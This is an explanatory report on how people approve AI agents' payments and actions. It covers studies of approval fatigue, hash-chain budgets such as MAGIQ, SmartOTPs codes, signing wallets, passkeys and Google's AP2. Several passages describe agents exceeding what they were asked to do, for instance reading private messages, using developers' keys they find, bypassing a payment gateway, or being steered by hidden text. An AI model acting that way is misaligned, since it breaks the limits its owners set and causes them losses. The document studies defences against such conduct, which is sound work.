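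People made better decisions when they had more to read, but they took about twice as long. The difference between the last two displays is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The second group saw the details of the action without its history, which is roughly what a signing wallet shows, and still approved 43% of the harmful requests.

If each decision took 33 seconds and each code took 14 seconds, approving 100 requests would take about 79 minutes. Somebody who did nothing else for eight hours could approve about 610. At that rate, they would use up one subtree in 54 working days and the whole tree in about 220 years.

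People can decide much faster if they don't think very hard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

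### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving." The company reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

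Anthropic published these results to argue for its automatic approval system, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers, like those in the other two experiments, were also working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they'd had something to lose. Even so, one dangerous request among many routine ones is closer to what the owner of the steel firm would face than a test in which half of the requests are harmful.

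*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes in public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload are the most likely explanation. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval rates for changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same months. But the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have got better.

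Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users turn it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. SmartOTPs has no such setting, but an owner tired of typing codes could get much the same effect by pointing a webcam at the authenticator or saving the seed on the computer. An agent on that computer might then be able to get the codes itself.

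Asking less often might help, but the evidence is mixed. Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could allow that kind of action, forbid it or make the agent ask every time. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

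People seem to take some decisions more seriously than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan is a bigger decision than a single command, though users may also reject a plan just because they would rather do the work differently.

None of these experiments asked people to type a code. Fetching a device and copying twelve words might make an owner stop and think, or might become as automatic as clicking a button. An owner who used codes only for three large payments a week would spend about 42 seconds a week typing them, and one subtree would last 210 years.

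## Have hash chains and Merkle trees been used to limit AI agents?

MAGIQ, a system published in May 2026, uses hash chains under a Merkle tree to limit how many messages an AI agent can send to other agents. But the agent holds the chains itself and uses them up without anyone's approval. No published system appears to require approval through SmartOTPs or a similar offline code device for an agent's actions.

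That last statement is based on four searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026, for papers since 2025. The searches covered SmartOTPs with agents, hash-chain budgets, offline codes before high-impact actions, and agent payments based on PayWord, a scheme from the 1990s. They did not cover the wider web or the news, so a company could be selling a similar product without having published a paper about it.

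Three works come close to limiting AI agents with these methods. Homoliak's thesis, *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains*, presents SmartOTPs as a second factor for cryptocurrency wallets. Kodathala and colleagues built a one-time-code option into a gateway outside the agent's reach, but only as a baseline to compare with their own design. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses a hash chain to record the actions that a device has authorised for an agent. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so an investigator can detect later changes to old entries, but the record doesn't limit what the agent does next.

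*SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists three places where existing systems control an agent's spending: a smart contract that the agent has to go through, an allowance on the currency itself, and a programmable wallet that checks each payment against the owner's rules. It does not list one-time codes among these controls.

### A budget of one-cent hashes

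The idea of using a hash chain as a budget goes back to PayWord, which Rivest and Shamir designed for buying web pages at a cent each (*PayWord and MicroMint*, 1996). A typical workstation of the time could compute 20,000 hashes a second but make only two digital signatures, so they wanted one signature to cover many payments.

Suppose a reader buys articles from an online newspaper. The reader's software picks a random value w₁₀₀ and hashes it 100 times to get w₀. The reader signs a commitment that contains w₀, the newspaper's name and the date. To pay one cent for the first article, the software sends w₁, and the newspaper hashes it once to check that it gives w₀. To pay one cent for the second, the software sends w₂. If the third costs five cents, the software skips ahead to w₇, which the newspaper hashes five times to reach w₂. At the end of the day, the newspaper sends w₇ and the commitment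 to a broker, who hashes w₇ seven times to check that it gives w₀, charges the reader seven cents and pays the newspaper.

The newspaper could compute w₃ to w₆ from w₇. This does no harm in PayWord, because the broker pays only for the furthest value, but the same weakness makes a single chain unsafe for approving separate requests.

A payment in PayWord doesn't identify what the reader is buying. Rivest and Shamir accept that a dishonest newspaper could take the cent and send nothing, and they compare the loss to a nickel lost in a candy machine. PayWord limits larger losses by making each chain valid for only one vendor and one day, and by letting the broker refuse to cover more than a set amount per day in case somebody steals the reader's signing key.

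People still use hash chains for metering. *SpexPay* (2026) charges for shared radio spectrum by having the user's device reveal one hash at regular intervals, and the length of the chain limits how long the session can last.

### How MAGIQ counts messages

Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*, apply the same idea to agents that work with other agents. Their unit is a message that carries a request or a reply, together with its data and context. An agent's owner, whom they call the user, sets four limits, and only one of them depends on hash chains:

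| What the owner limits | How MAGIQ enforces it |
|---|---|
| Which agents it may contact or answer | A central registry, called the Provider, refuses to connect it to others |
| The number of sessions with another agent | The Provider counts them |
| The number of messages in a session | Each message uses up one value from a hash chain |
| The length of time it may be active | The other agent checks the time |

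Suppose the steel firm's owner lets an agent send ten messages to a supplier's agent. The message limit works like this:

1. The firm's agent picks a starting value s₀ and builds a chain of ten steps. It sends the end value, s₁₀, to the owner's software.
2. The owner's software signs s₁₀ together with the number 10.
3. In its first message, the firm's agent includes s₁₀, the signature and s₉. The supplier's agent checks the signature and checks that s₉ leads to s₁₀.
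4. The second message carries s₈, the third carries s₇, and so on. The supplier's agent checks each value with one hash and reduces its count by one.
5. The tenth message carries s₀. After that, the supplier's agent accepts no more messages in the session.

The supplier's agent has its own chain for its replies, and the agent's owner signs that chain. If the two owners set different limits, the lower one applies.

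Each step of the chain follows this formula, where H is a hash function and j is the number of the step:

sⱼ = H(sⱼ₋₁, j, session, other agent)

The last two inputs tie the chain to one session with one agent. If the firm's agent tried to use the same values with a second supplier, that supplier's agent would put its own name into the formula and the check would fail. The step number shows how much of the budget is left. The owner signs the chain's length, so the agent can't give itself a longer chain.

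The starting value, s₀, comes from a pseudorandom function of the session and the two agents' names. A pseudorandom function needs a secret key, but the formula Avizheh and colleagues give for s₀ does not show one. In their design, the other agent recomputes s₀ at the end as a final check. Anyone building MAGIQ would have to decide where the key comes from and when the other agent learns it, because someone who knew s₀ in advance could compute the whole chain.

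### A Merkle tree for several agents

The Merkle tree is used when one agent coordinates several others. Suppose the owner wants quotes from three suppliers and allows 40 messages in all. A single chain of 40 values would not work well, because each supplier's agent would receive only some of the values and would need a count of those the others had received.

The firm's agent therefore builds four chains of ten, assigns at least one to each supplier, and gives the spare to whichever supplier it expects to need more messages. The owner's software builds a Merkle tree over the four end values and signs the root together with the number 10. Each supplier's agent receives the root, the signature, the end value of its own chain and a Merkle proof consisting of two hashes. The supplier's agent can then count the messages in its own session without knowing anything about the other sessions. With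 m chains of length n, the firm's agent can send m × n messages.

This is the same multiplication as in SmartOTPs, but the two systems use up their chains in different orders. MAGIQ goes straight down a chain, because messages in a session arrive one after another and an old value is no longer needed. SmartOTPs takes one code from every chain before going deeper, because an old request may still be waiting when the owner confirms a new one. MAGIQ also needs a new tree for each task, while a SmartOTPs tree can last for years.

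An agent doesn't always know in advance whom it will need to contact, so the owner's software creates a set of one-time signing keys, puts the matching public keys under the Merkle tree, and gives the private keys to the agent. The agent can then authorise a new chain for each new contact without going back to the owner. Avizheh and colleagues assume that the agent never uses a key twice, which is a strong assumption because the budget is supposed to limit that same agent.

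### Who has to be honest

MAGIQ relies on the users and the certificate authority that vouches for their public keys to be honest. It also relies on the Provider to follow the rules, although the Provider may learn things about the agents. The owner's software, protected by trusted hardware, checks the limits and makes the signatures. The attacker may control the network, own a quantum computer and have taken over any number of agents. Those agents can share their secrets, copy themselves and ignore the protocol.

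Avizheh and colleagues guarantee the message budget only if at least one of the two agents in a session is honest, because each agent's budget depends on the other agent's checks. This is a serious limitation for the firm, since a fraudster posing as a supplier might run one agent and mislead the other with hidden text, and then neither would count messages reliably. In SmartOTPs the wallet contract does the checking, so the payee does not have to be honest.

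Avizheh and colleagues' proof is otherwise quite strong. For each part of MAGIQ, they describe an ideal version in which an incorruptible party enforces the rules, and show that no outside observer could tell the real protocol from the ideal one. Cryptographers call this approach universal composability, and its guarantees still hold when the protocol runs alongside others. The theorem covers registration, permission to make contact, sessions between two agents and sessions with several. It assumes that nobody can forge a signature and, like the proof for T/Key, treats the hash function as perfectly random.

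The proof also makes the common simplifying assumption that the attacker chose which agents to take over before the protocol started. An agent that goes wrong mid-session after reading a poisoned reply does not strictly fit this assumption, but the count should still hold because the other agent would check its values in the same way.

MAGIQ also makes each message traceable to the agent that sent it and that agent's owner. If one agent asks another to write part of an attack program, the second can prove who asked. Like Ganesan's record, this proof is useful after the event.

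### What it costs compared with SAGA

Avizheh and colleagues compared MAGIQ with *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that two of them had worked on. *SAGA* also uses a central Provider, but the owner of the receiving agent sets the limits. In one example, Alice's calendar agent may use 15 "one-time keys" to contact another agent, while other calendar agents at the same company get ten. Software gives the agents these keys without involving a person, so they are not one-time codes in the SmartOTPs sense.

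Each key lets the two agents set up an access token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. If that maximum were ten, Alice's agent could make 150 requests in all. Syros and colleagues note that a higher maximum means contacting the Provider less often, but it also lets a compromised agent do more before it needs a new key.

SAGA's limit therefore protects an agent from too many incoming requests. The steel firm's owner, who wants to restrain the firm's own agent, would have to rely on limits that other people set. MAGIQ lets the owners of both agents set a limit.

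The three tasks in the comparison were arranging a meeting, handling email about expenses and writing a text together. The agents were in Europe and Asia, the Provider was in the western United States, and each session allowed ten requests.

| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| User's work to register, once | 2.3 ms | 36 s |
| User's work to register an agent, once | 15 ms | 36 s |
| Sending agent's work per message | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
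| Receiving agent's work per message | 0.26 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Data exchanged to open a session | 2.1 KB | 88.7 KB |
| Data exchanged per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Time added to a task with two agents | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

The 36 seconds are spent preparing a tree of one-time signing keys for XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers. Signatures and certificates of this kind are long, so opening a session takes about 42 times as much data as in SAGA. After that, each message needs little more than a couple of hashes, and the sending agent does about a fiftieth of the work.

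Only about 0.02 of the 0.176 seconds is cryptography, and the rest is spent reaching the Provider and getting an answer. The language models took between 7 and 36 seconds on these tasks, so MAGIQ added at most about 2.4% to their time. With a third agent, MAGIQ added 0.336 seconds. Counting an agent's messages with hash chains is therefore fast enough for everyday use.

These experiments measured speed and data but did not test how well the limits work when an agent misbehaves. The users and their agents also shared one computer, so there was no air gap.

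### A budget is not an approval

MAGIQ gives an agent an allowance, counted in messages, while SmartOTPs asks for approval each time:

| | MAGIQ | SmartOTPs |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the unused values | The agent | The person, in the authenticator |
| What the person agrees to | A number of messages, in advance | One recorded request at a time |
| What one value releases | Any message to a particular agent in a particular session | The request with that number |
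| Who checks the value | The other agent | The wallet contract |
| What a hijacked agent can do alone | Use up the rest of the budget | Prepare requests and wait |

Typing codes would be impractical for MAGIQ's purpose. Two agents may exchange ten messages in a few seconds to find an hour that is free in both calendars, and someone would have to copy out 120 words for that exchange.

But a message count is a poor measure of danger. An agent with a budget of ten messages could ask ten questions about delivery dates, or it could order £40,000 of steel in its first message. Lowering the budget to five would make the agent less useful without making that order less likely. PayWord's chain did measure money, because Rivest and Shamir fixed the value of each hash at one cent.

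MAGIQ also counts only messages between agents, so if the firm's agent has its own tool for bank transfers, it can pay a fraudster without using up any values.

Other designs try to limit spending and damage more directly, with software rules. *AESP* (2026) applies eight checks to each of an agent's payments, including a limit per transaction, a list of permitted addresses, a review of first payments and an overall budget. The person must confirm any increase in a spending limit biometrically, much as changing the daily limit in SmartOTPs requires a signature and a code. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including the number of irreversible effects and the total damage the agent could do. An agent can delegate part of its authority to another agent, but the ceilings can only go down when it does.

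These limits come closer to what the owner cares about, but somebody has to decide which actions count as irreversible and how much damage each could do. A hash chain can prove that an agent has used seven units out of ten, whatever the units represent, but it can't help with those decisions.

PayWord describes one use of a hash chain that looks more like SmartOTPs, because the party granting permission holds the chain and can stop releasing values at any time. Instead of circulating a list of bad accounts, the broker could keep a chain of 31 values and send the reader one each day, only while the account was in good standing. Vendors would ask for the day's value before accepting a payment. Rivest and Shamir credit the idea to Micali. However, each value renews a general permission for the day and does not approve any particular purchase.

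### Actions outside a blockchain

Most of what agents do doesn't involve a blockchain. Homoliak and colleagues call their protocol general, but they claim only that it could add a second factor to "any smart contract application". That could include a contract that does something other than hold money, but not a bank account, a web server or an email system.

The hash functions would work just as well on an ordinary server, which can store a Merkle root, number the requests and check a twelve-word code against a membership proof. Unlike the wallet contract, though, the server is not the only way to reach the money, and a single party could alter its records.

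Suppose the steel firm pays its suppliers from an ordinary bank account. The bank doesn't accept SmartOTPs codes, so the firm would need a gateway, a separate computer that holds the bank login and makes a payment only after it receives the right code. This would restrain the agent only if the gateway alone had the login. If the owner had once shared the login with the agent to save time, as some bank customers apparently have, the agent could pay the invoice without going through the gateway.

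The same problem affects software. According to Ganesan, coding agents publish software and operate cloud services with developers' access keys, which are stored where the model can read them. A company could require a code before its gateway released a new version of its website, but an agent that found a developer's key could release it without the code. The company would first have to remove the agent's access to those keys, which may be more work than installing the gateway.

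The gateway must also carry out exactly what the person approved. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which covers actions such as deploying software, disclosing data and sending commands to devices, points out that a person may approve one version of an action and a later version may run. A wallet contract avoids this by storing the payee and amount before the owner reveals the code. Those details fit on a small screen. To approve a new version of a website this way, the gateway would have to store the exact files, and the owner would have to approve thousands of lines of code from a much shorter description.

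Whoever administers the gateway can change its rules, so the agent must not have an administrator's account on it. If an agent can act directly, for example by changing files in a folder it can write to, no verifier checks the action first. A code could protect those files only after the owner had removed the agent's access to the folder and made it send its changes through a verifier.

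## How does it compare with signing devices and passkeys?

A person can also approve an agent's action by signing its details instead of copying a code. Ledger, which makes signing wallets, already offers this to people who own its devices. Agent Authenticator, which relies on passkeys, exists only as a design. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a published specification that an industry group is turning into a standard.

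### A signing wallet on its own

Ledger's Agent Stack is a set of open-source tools that let an agent prepare cryptocurrency transactions but not sign them. According to Ledger (2026), more than 1,000 agents took part in a private trial before the company opened a preview in June. The full launch followed on 16 July (The Block, *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions*, 2026).

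One of the tools is a program for managing the owner's own accounts. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send 100 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. In Ledger's documentation, the payment goes like this:

1. The owner plugs the signing wallet into the computer.
2. The agent plans the payment and runs a trial command, which shows the fee without sending anything.
3. Once the owner agrees, the agent runs the real command, which passes the transaction to the signing wallet.
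4. The owner reads the transaction on the device and confirms it there, and the device signs.

The agent can look up balances without the device. Another tool, Agent Intent, suits agents that work while the owner is away. The agent queues each proposed transaction, and the owner later approves or rejects it with the signing wallet.

This is very close to the first stage of SmartOTPs, where the owner also reads a payment on a signing wallet and presses a button. In both systems, an agent that controls the laptop can't alter the wallet's display. The twelve-word code in SmartOTPs adds protection against somebody who has stolen the signing key, and gives the owner some time to reconsider between signing and paying. With a signing wallet alone, the firm's £40,000 would be on its way as soon as the software sent the signed payment. Ledger's tools also work with accounts that need signatures from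 several people, which also limits the damage from one stolen key.

Unlike the SmartOTPs authenticator, Ledger's device is connected to the agent's computer. Ledger argues that a compromised agent can request a signature from the device but can't make it sign without the owner's approval. This is true as long as the device has no flaw that software on the computer could exploit. SmartOTPs still has some of that risk, because it also needs a connected signing wallet.

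Ledger has also been restricting blind signing. It announced in *3rd quarter of 2026* (2026) that from September its Ethereum app would no longer sign one common type of structured message when it receives only the hash. The owner still needs something to check the account number against.

Agent Stack also has uses beyond cryptocurrency that a SmartOTPs wallet contract cannot support. In one of Ledger's examples, the agent finds a flight to Lisbon for under $300 and drafts a payment through Mastercard, and the owner confirms the exact charge on the device. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) adds that the devices can encrypt an agent's secrets and control access to services such as GitHub, where programmers store code.

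In Ledger's wider design, policies determine what can happen automatically, and people approve only what is high-risk or falls outside the policies. For now, according to the documentation, Ledger's tools require a physical confirmation for every transaction. Ledger also warns that the tools are in early development and may change.

### A passkey on the person's phone

A passkey is a signing key that replaces a password. A phone, computer or security key holds it for one website or service. It works only after the person responds, for example with a fingerprint, so an agent can't use it by itself.

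Ganesan makes use of this in Agent Authenticator. Despite the name, it isn't an offline device like the authenticator in SmartOTPs. It is a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps the agent's own keys in secure hardware. Suppose a company wants to approve each new version of the software it publishes:

1. In advance, a person uses a passkey to sign a mandate. It lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date.
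2. The agent asks to publish a new version. The program checks the mandate and finds that this action needs fresh approval.
3. The program puts together a record of the request, which includes the action, the service's address, a new random value from the service and a counter that only goes up.
4. The program sends a summary of the action to the person's phone. If the person agrees, the passkey signs the hash of the record.
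5. The service checks the signature, the random value and the counter, then gives the agent a short-lived access token.

The signature covers the action, so nobody can use it to approve a different action, and the random value stops anyone from using it twice. SmartOTPs provides the same two protections less directly, through the contract's numbered list.

The display is weaker than a signing wallet's, though, because a passkey signs a hash and the person has to trust the phone's software to show a summary that matches it. The phone is also online. It still helps as a second screen if the agent has no access to it, but the design also allows approval on the computer where the agent works. Ganesan's analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on that computer.

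In return, the person needs no new device, and the design would fit the services that coding agents already use. Ganesan thinks it would have blocked Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole programmers' publishing tokens and copied itself into their software packages, because every publication would have needed a person's approval. This judgement is based on reports of the attack and is untested, since Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. Ganesan also acknowledges that approval fatigue could undermine the design.

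*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes something similar for organisations. In the main example, an agent requests permission to release a $2.4 million bank transfer. Two named people must each sign the hash of that exact transfer within 15 minutes, after seeing a readable version of it. The agent can't approve its own request, and each approval works only once. In the strongest arrangement, the system that carries out the transfer checks the signatures itself. The proposal also uses a Merkle tree, but as a log that lets an auditor confirm the approval later without relying on the company's own records. Schrock has submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, but it is an individual's draft and expires in January 2027.

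### Google's signed mandates

AP2 is for purchases, with any method of payment. Its specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If the steel firm's agent placed an order on a supplier's website with the owner present, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The supplier's system signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and sends it to the agent.
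2. The agent prepares two mandates and ties both to the checkout with a hash. One will show the supplier that the owner agreed to the order, and the other will show the payment provider that the owner agreed to pay for it.
3. A "trusted surface" displays the purchase and gets the owner's signature. This is a screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model involved.
4. The payment provider checks its mandate and releases the payment details. The supplier checks the other mandate against the checkout it created, then takes the payment.

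If the agent changed the price or the quantity, the hash would no longer match. But a fraudster posing as the supplier could also sign a checkout, so the owner still has to recognise who is asking for the money.

The trusted surface does not have to be a separate device. AP2 lets one company play several or all of its roles, so the company that runs the agent could also run the screen where the owner checks the agent's work. How well the agent and the screen are kept separate would then depend on that company.

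In AP2's other mode, the owner is absent and has signed only an allowance, which contains a set of limits and the agent's public key. The agent later finds a purchase within those limits and signs it with its own key. Google's example is buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. To stop an agent from using one set of limits for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present them again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule is addressed to the agent, which the specification doesn't trust.

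AP2 is further along than Agent Authenticator, but it isn't finished. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which is using it as a starting point for its own specifications in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. In a Japanese announcement of new shopping features from May 2026, *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介*, Google said it planned to bring AP2 to its products within months, beginning with its agent Gemini Spark.

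In July, Spark's online payments needed a person's approval (Thurrott, 2026). By late November, Google's Gemini assistant could shop with a budget, according to PYMNTS's *Google Brings Its Wallet to iPhone as Apple Pay Gets New Leader* (2026). That sounds like AP2's second mode, although a budget feature could also work without AP2.

AP2's signed mandates are good evidence in a dispute because they record what the owner saw and agreed to. But as Luitel points out, AP2 does not determine who bears the loss.

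| | SmartOTPs | Ledger Agent Stack | Agent Authenticator | AP2, owner present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | The signature covers the payment, and the code covers its number | One transaction | One action at one service | One checkout and its payment |
| Where the person reads it | Signing wallet | Signing wallet | Phone or computer | Trusted surface |
| Connection | Signing wallet connected, authenticator offline | Connected | Online | Online |
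| Special devices | Signing wallet and authenticator | Signing wallet | None beyond a device that holds a passkey | None specified |
| State in late 2026 | Research prototype from 2020 | Available, in early development | Design | Specification, with standards work under way |

### What the 2020 measurements are worth now

Homoliak and colleagues compared SmartOTPs with two wallet contracts that require signatures from more than one key. Ethereum measures a contract's work in units called gas, and the user pays a price for each unit. At the prices of 2 May 2020, which were $211 for one unit of Ethereum's currency, ether, and five billionths of an ether for one unit of gas, the comparison looks like this:

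| | Gas per transfer | Cost at 2020 prices | User actions | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOTPs | About 139,000 | $0.15 | 33 | One signing wallet and one authenticator |
| Gnosis Wallet | About 275,000 | $0.29 | 39 | Two signing wallets |
| TrezorMultisig2of3 | About 95,000 | $0.10 | Not counted | Three Trezor signing wallets |

Homoliak and colleagues give $0.20 per transfer for a large tree with hash chains, which uses slightly more gas. They seem to have rounded the figure up.

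The Trezor contract is probably cheapest because it receives both signatures in one transaction, whereas SmartOTPs and Gnosis each need two. The figures for Trezor and Gnosis each come from a single example transfer, so they are only a rough guide.

Dollar figures for these transfers soon go out of date because the prices of gas and ether change constantly. If gas cost one billionth of an ether and an ether cost $3,000, for example, a SmartOTPs transfer would cost about 42 cents, a Gnosis transfer 83 cents and a Trezor transfer 29 cents. The ranking stays the same at any prices because SmartOTPs uses about half as much gas as Gnosis and one and a half times as much as the Trezor contract.

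Changes in the gas that Ethereum charges for each step of a contract's work could alter the ranking. In 2021, for instance, Ethereum raised the charge for reading a stored value for the first time in a transaction from 800 gas to 2,100. Somebody would have to run all three contracts again to find out how they compare today, and the test should include newer wallet contracts. None of these fees would matter for a £40,000 payment, but for an agent that buys articles at a few pence each, any of them could exceed the price of the article.

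The count of user actions is weak evidence that SmartOTPs is easier to use, because Homoliak and colleagues did not time anybody and counted typing twelve words into a field the same as one click.

The authenticator's low price is more likely to have lasted. Its parts cost less than $5, though a finished product would also have to cover a case, assembly and software updates. But the device only has to compute hashes, which a very simple chip can do, while a second signing wallet needs a more advanced chip. That second wallet is the fairest comparison. An owner content with Ledger's arrangement needs only one device, and one who uses a passkey on a phone may not need to buy anything.

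### When a short code still helps

In 2020, the argument for short codes depended on people typing them or on the authenticator having a tiny screen. An ordinary signature is 64 bytes, or 48 words. At the typing speed Homoliak and colleagues use, typing one takes 56 seconds, compared with 14 for a SmartOTPs code.

The signature needs a QR code of 33 by 33 squares, while the one-time code fits in 21 by 21. The prototype's screen is only 64 pixels high, so each square of the larger grid could be one pixel wide, which would be hard to scan. Either grid would fit easily on a phone-sized screen. If the computer has a camera, the owner scans once in both cases, so the short code saves almost no time.

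A camera on the offline device makes a bigger difference. The device can scan the whole payment from the computer, show the payee and amount on its own screen, and display the signature as a QR code for the computer to scan. Some commercial signing wallets work this way, including Ellipal's. They have no data connection, yet they show the owner what the approval is for, which the SmartOTPs authenticator can't do. But they have to process data from a computer that an agent may control. The SmartOTPs authenticator accepts only a number that the owner types, so much less can go wrong.

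Short codes remain useful when the computer has no camera, or when one person reads a code to another over the phone. Todd (2013) proposed the second use for Bitcoin in *Two factor wallet with one-time-passwords*, which divides the owner's money into savings and a smaller spending balance. Each code consists of six words, as in S/KEY, and releases a fixed amount from savings when the owner also provides a signature. The code doesn't fix where the money goes, so using one would be more like topping up an agent's allowance than approving the steel payment. Todd described this system five years before the first version of SmartOTPs, which Homoliak and colleagues believed was the first to use one-time codes on a public blockchain. Zindros (2021), in *Hours of Horus*, removes the signing key, so a code of six letters and digits is enough to spend the money. An air-gapped device displays a new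 code as time passes, and a contract stores the root of a Merkle tree of encrypted codes. Six characters would normally be far too easy to guess, but here every guess requires a blockchain transaction, so guessing soon becomes extremely expensive. The scheme depends on witness encryption, which Zindros describes as currently impractical.

### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out an ordinary signature's private key from its public key, but the best known general quantum attack on hashes only speeds up guessing. SmartOTPs codes therefore have some resistance to quantum computers, although this was not a main aim of the design.

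Homoliak and colleagues start from earlier research, which found that a quantum attack would reduce the security of SHA-3 from 256 bits to 166. From this they estimate that codes with 128-bit security against ordinary computers would have 98-bit security against a quantum computer. Restoring 128-bit security would take codes of about 205 bits.

They don't show their working, and the two results don't seem to come from the same method. Multiplying 128 by 256/166 and adding the usual eight bits for 64 leaves gives 205, but applying the same ratio in the other direction gives 83 bits for today's codes, not 98. Even 83 bits would mean about 10²⁵ steps on a kind of machine that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale, so the difference poses little risk to a wallet's owner.

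The estimate also covers only the codes. The owner still signs every request with an ordinary signature, and anyone can read the matching public key on the blockchain. An attacker with a powerful quantum computer could compute the signing key from it and make requests, so only the codes would protect the money. Ethereum has the same weakness, because its validators vote with signatures that such a computer could forge. If the attacker could take over the blockchain, neither the owner's signature nor the codes would help much.

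Signatures built only from hashes resist quantum attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, approved one such scheme, XMSS, in 2020 and published another, SLH-DSA, in 2024. MAGIQ uses XMSS, which has the same parts as SmartOTPs. Each leaf of its Merkle tree has 67 hash chains under it, and the signer reveals one value from each chain. The message determines how far along each chain that value lies, which ties the signature to a particular payment.

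That is also why the signatures are so long. With 32-byte hashes and a tree of 1,024 leaves, a signature contains the 67 chain values, ten hashes for the membership proof, one random value and a four-byte leaf number:

32 × (67 + 10 + 1) + 4 = 2,500 bytes

Each leaf can safely sign only once, so this tree supports 1,024 signatures. A tree with about a million leaves makes each signature 2,820 bytes long. With SLH-DSA, the signer doesn't have to track used leaves, but signatures range from 7,856 to 49,856 bytes.

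| What the person carries across | Bytes | Words | Time to type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOTPs code | 16 | 12 | 14 seconds |
| SmartOTPs code, lengthened to 205 bits | 26 | 19 | 22 seconds |
| Ordinary signature | 64 | 48 | 56 seconds |
| Smallest XMSS signature above | 2,500 | About 1,800 | 35 minutes |
| Smallest SLH-DSA signature | 7,856 | About 5,700 | Nearly 2 hours |

The last two are too long to type, so SmartOTPs keeps a clear advantage over quantum-resistant signatures when the owner has to copy the approval by hand. With a camera the gap is much smaller, because the largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes. The XMSS signature would fit into one code and the SLH-DSA signature into three, if the screen is sharp enough to show a grid of 177 by 177 squares.
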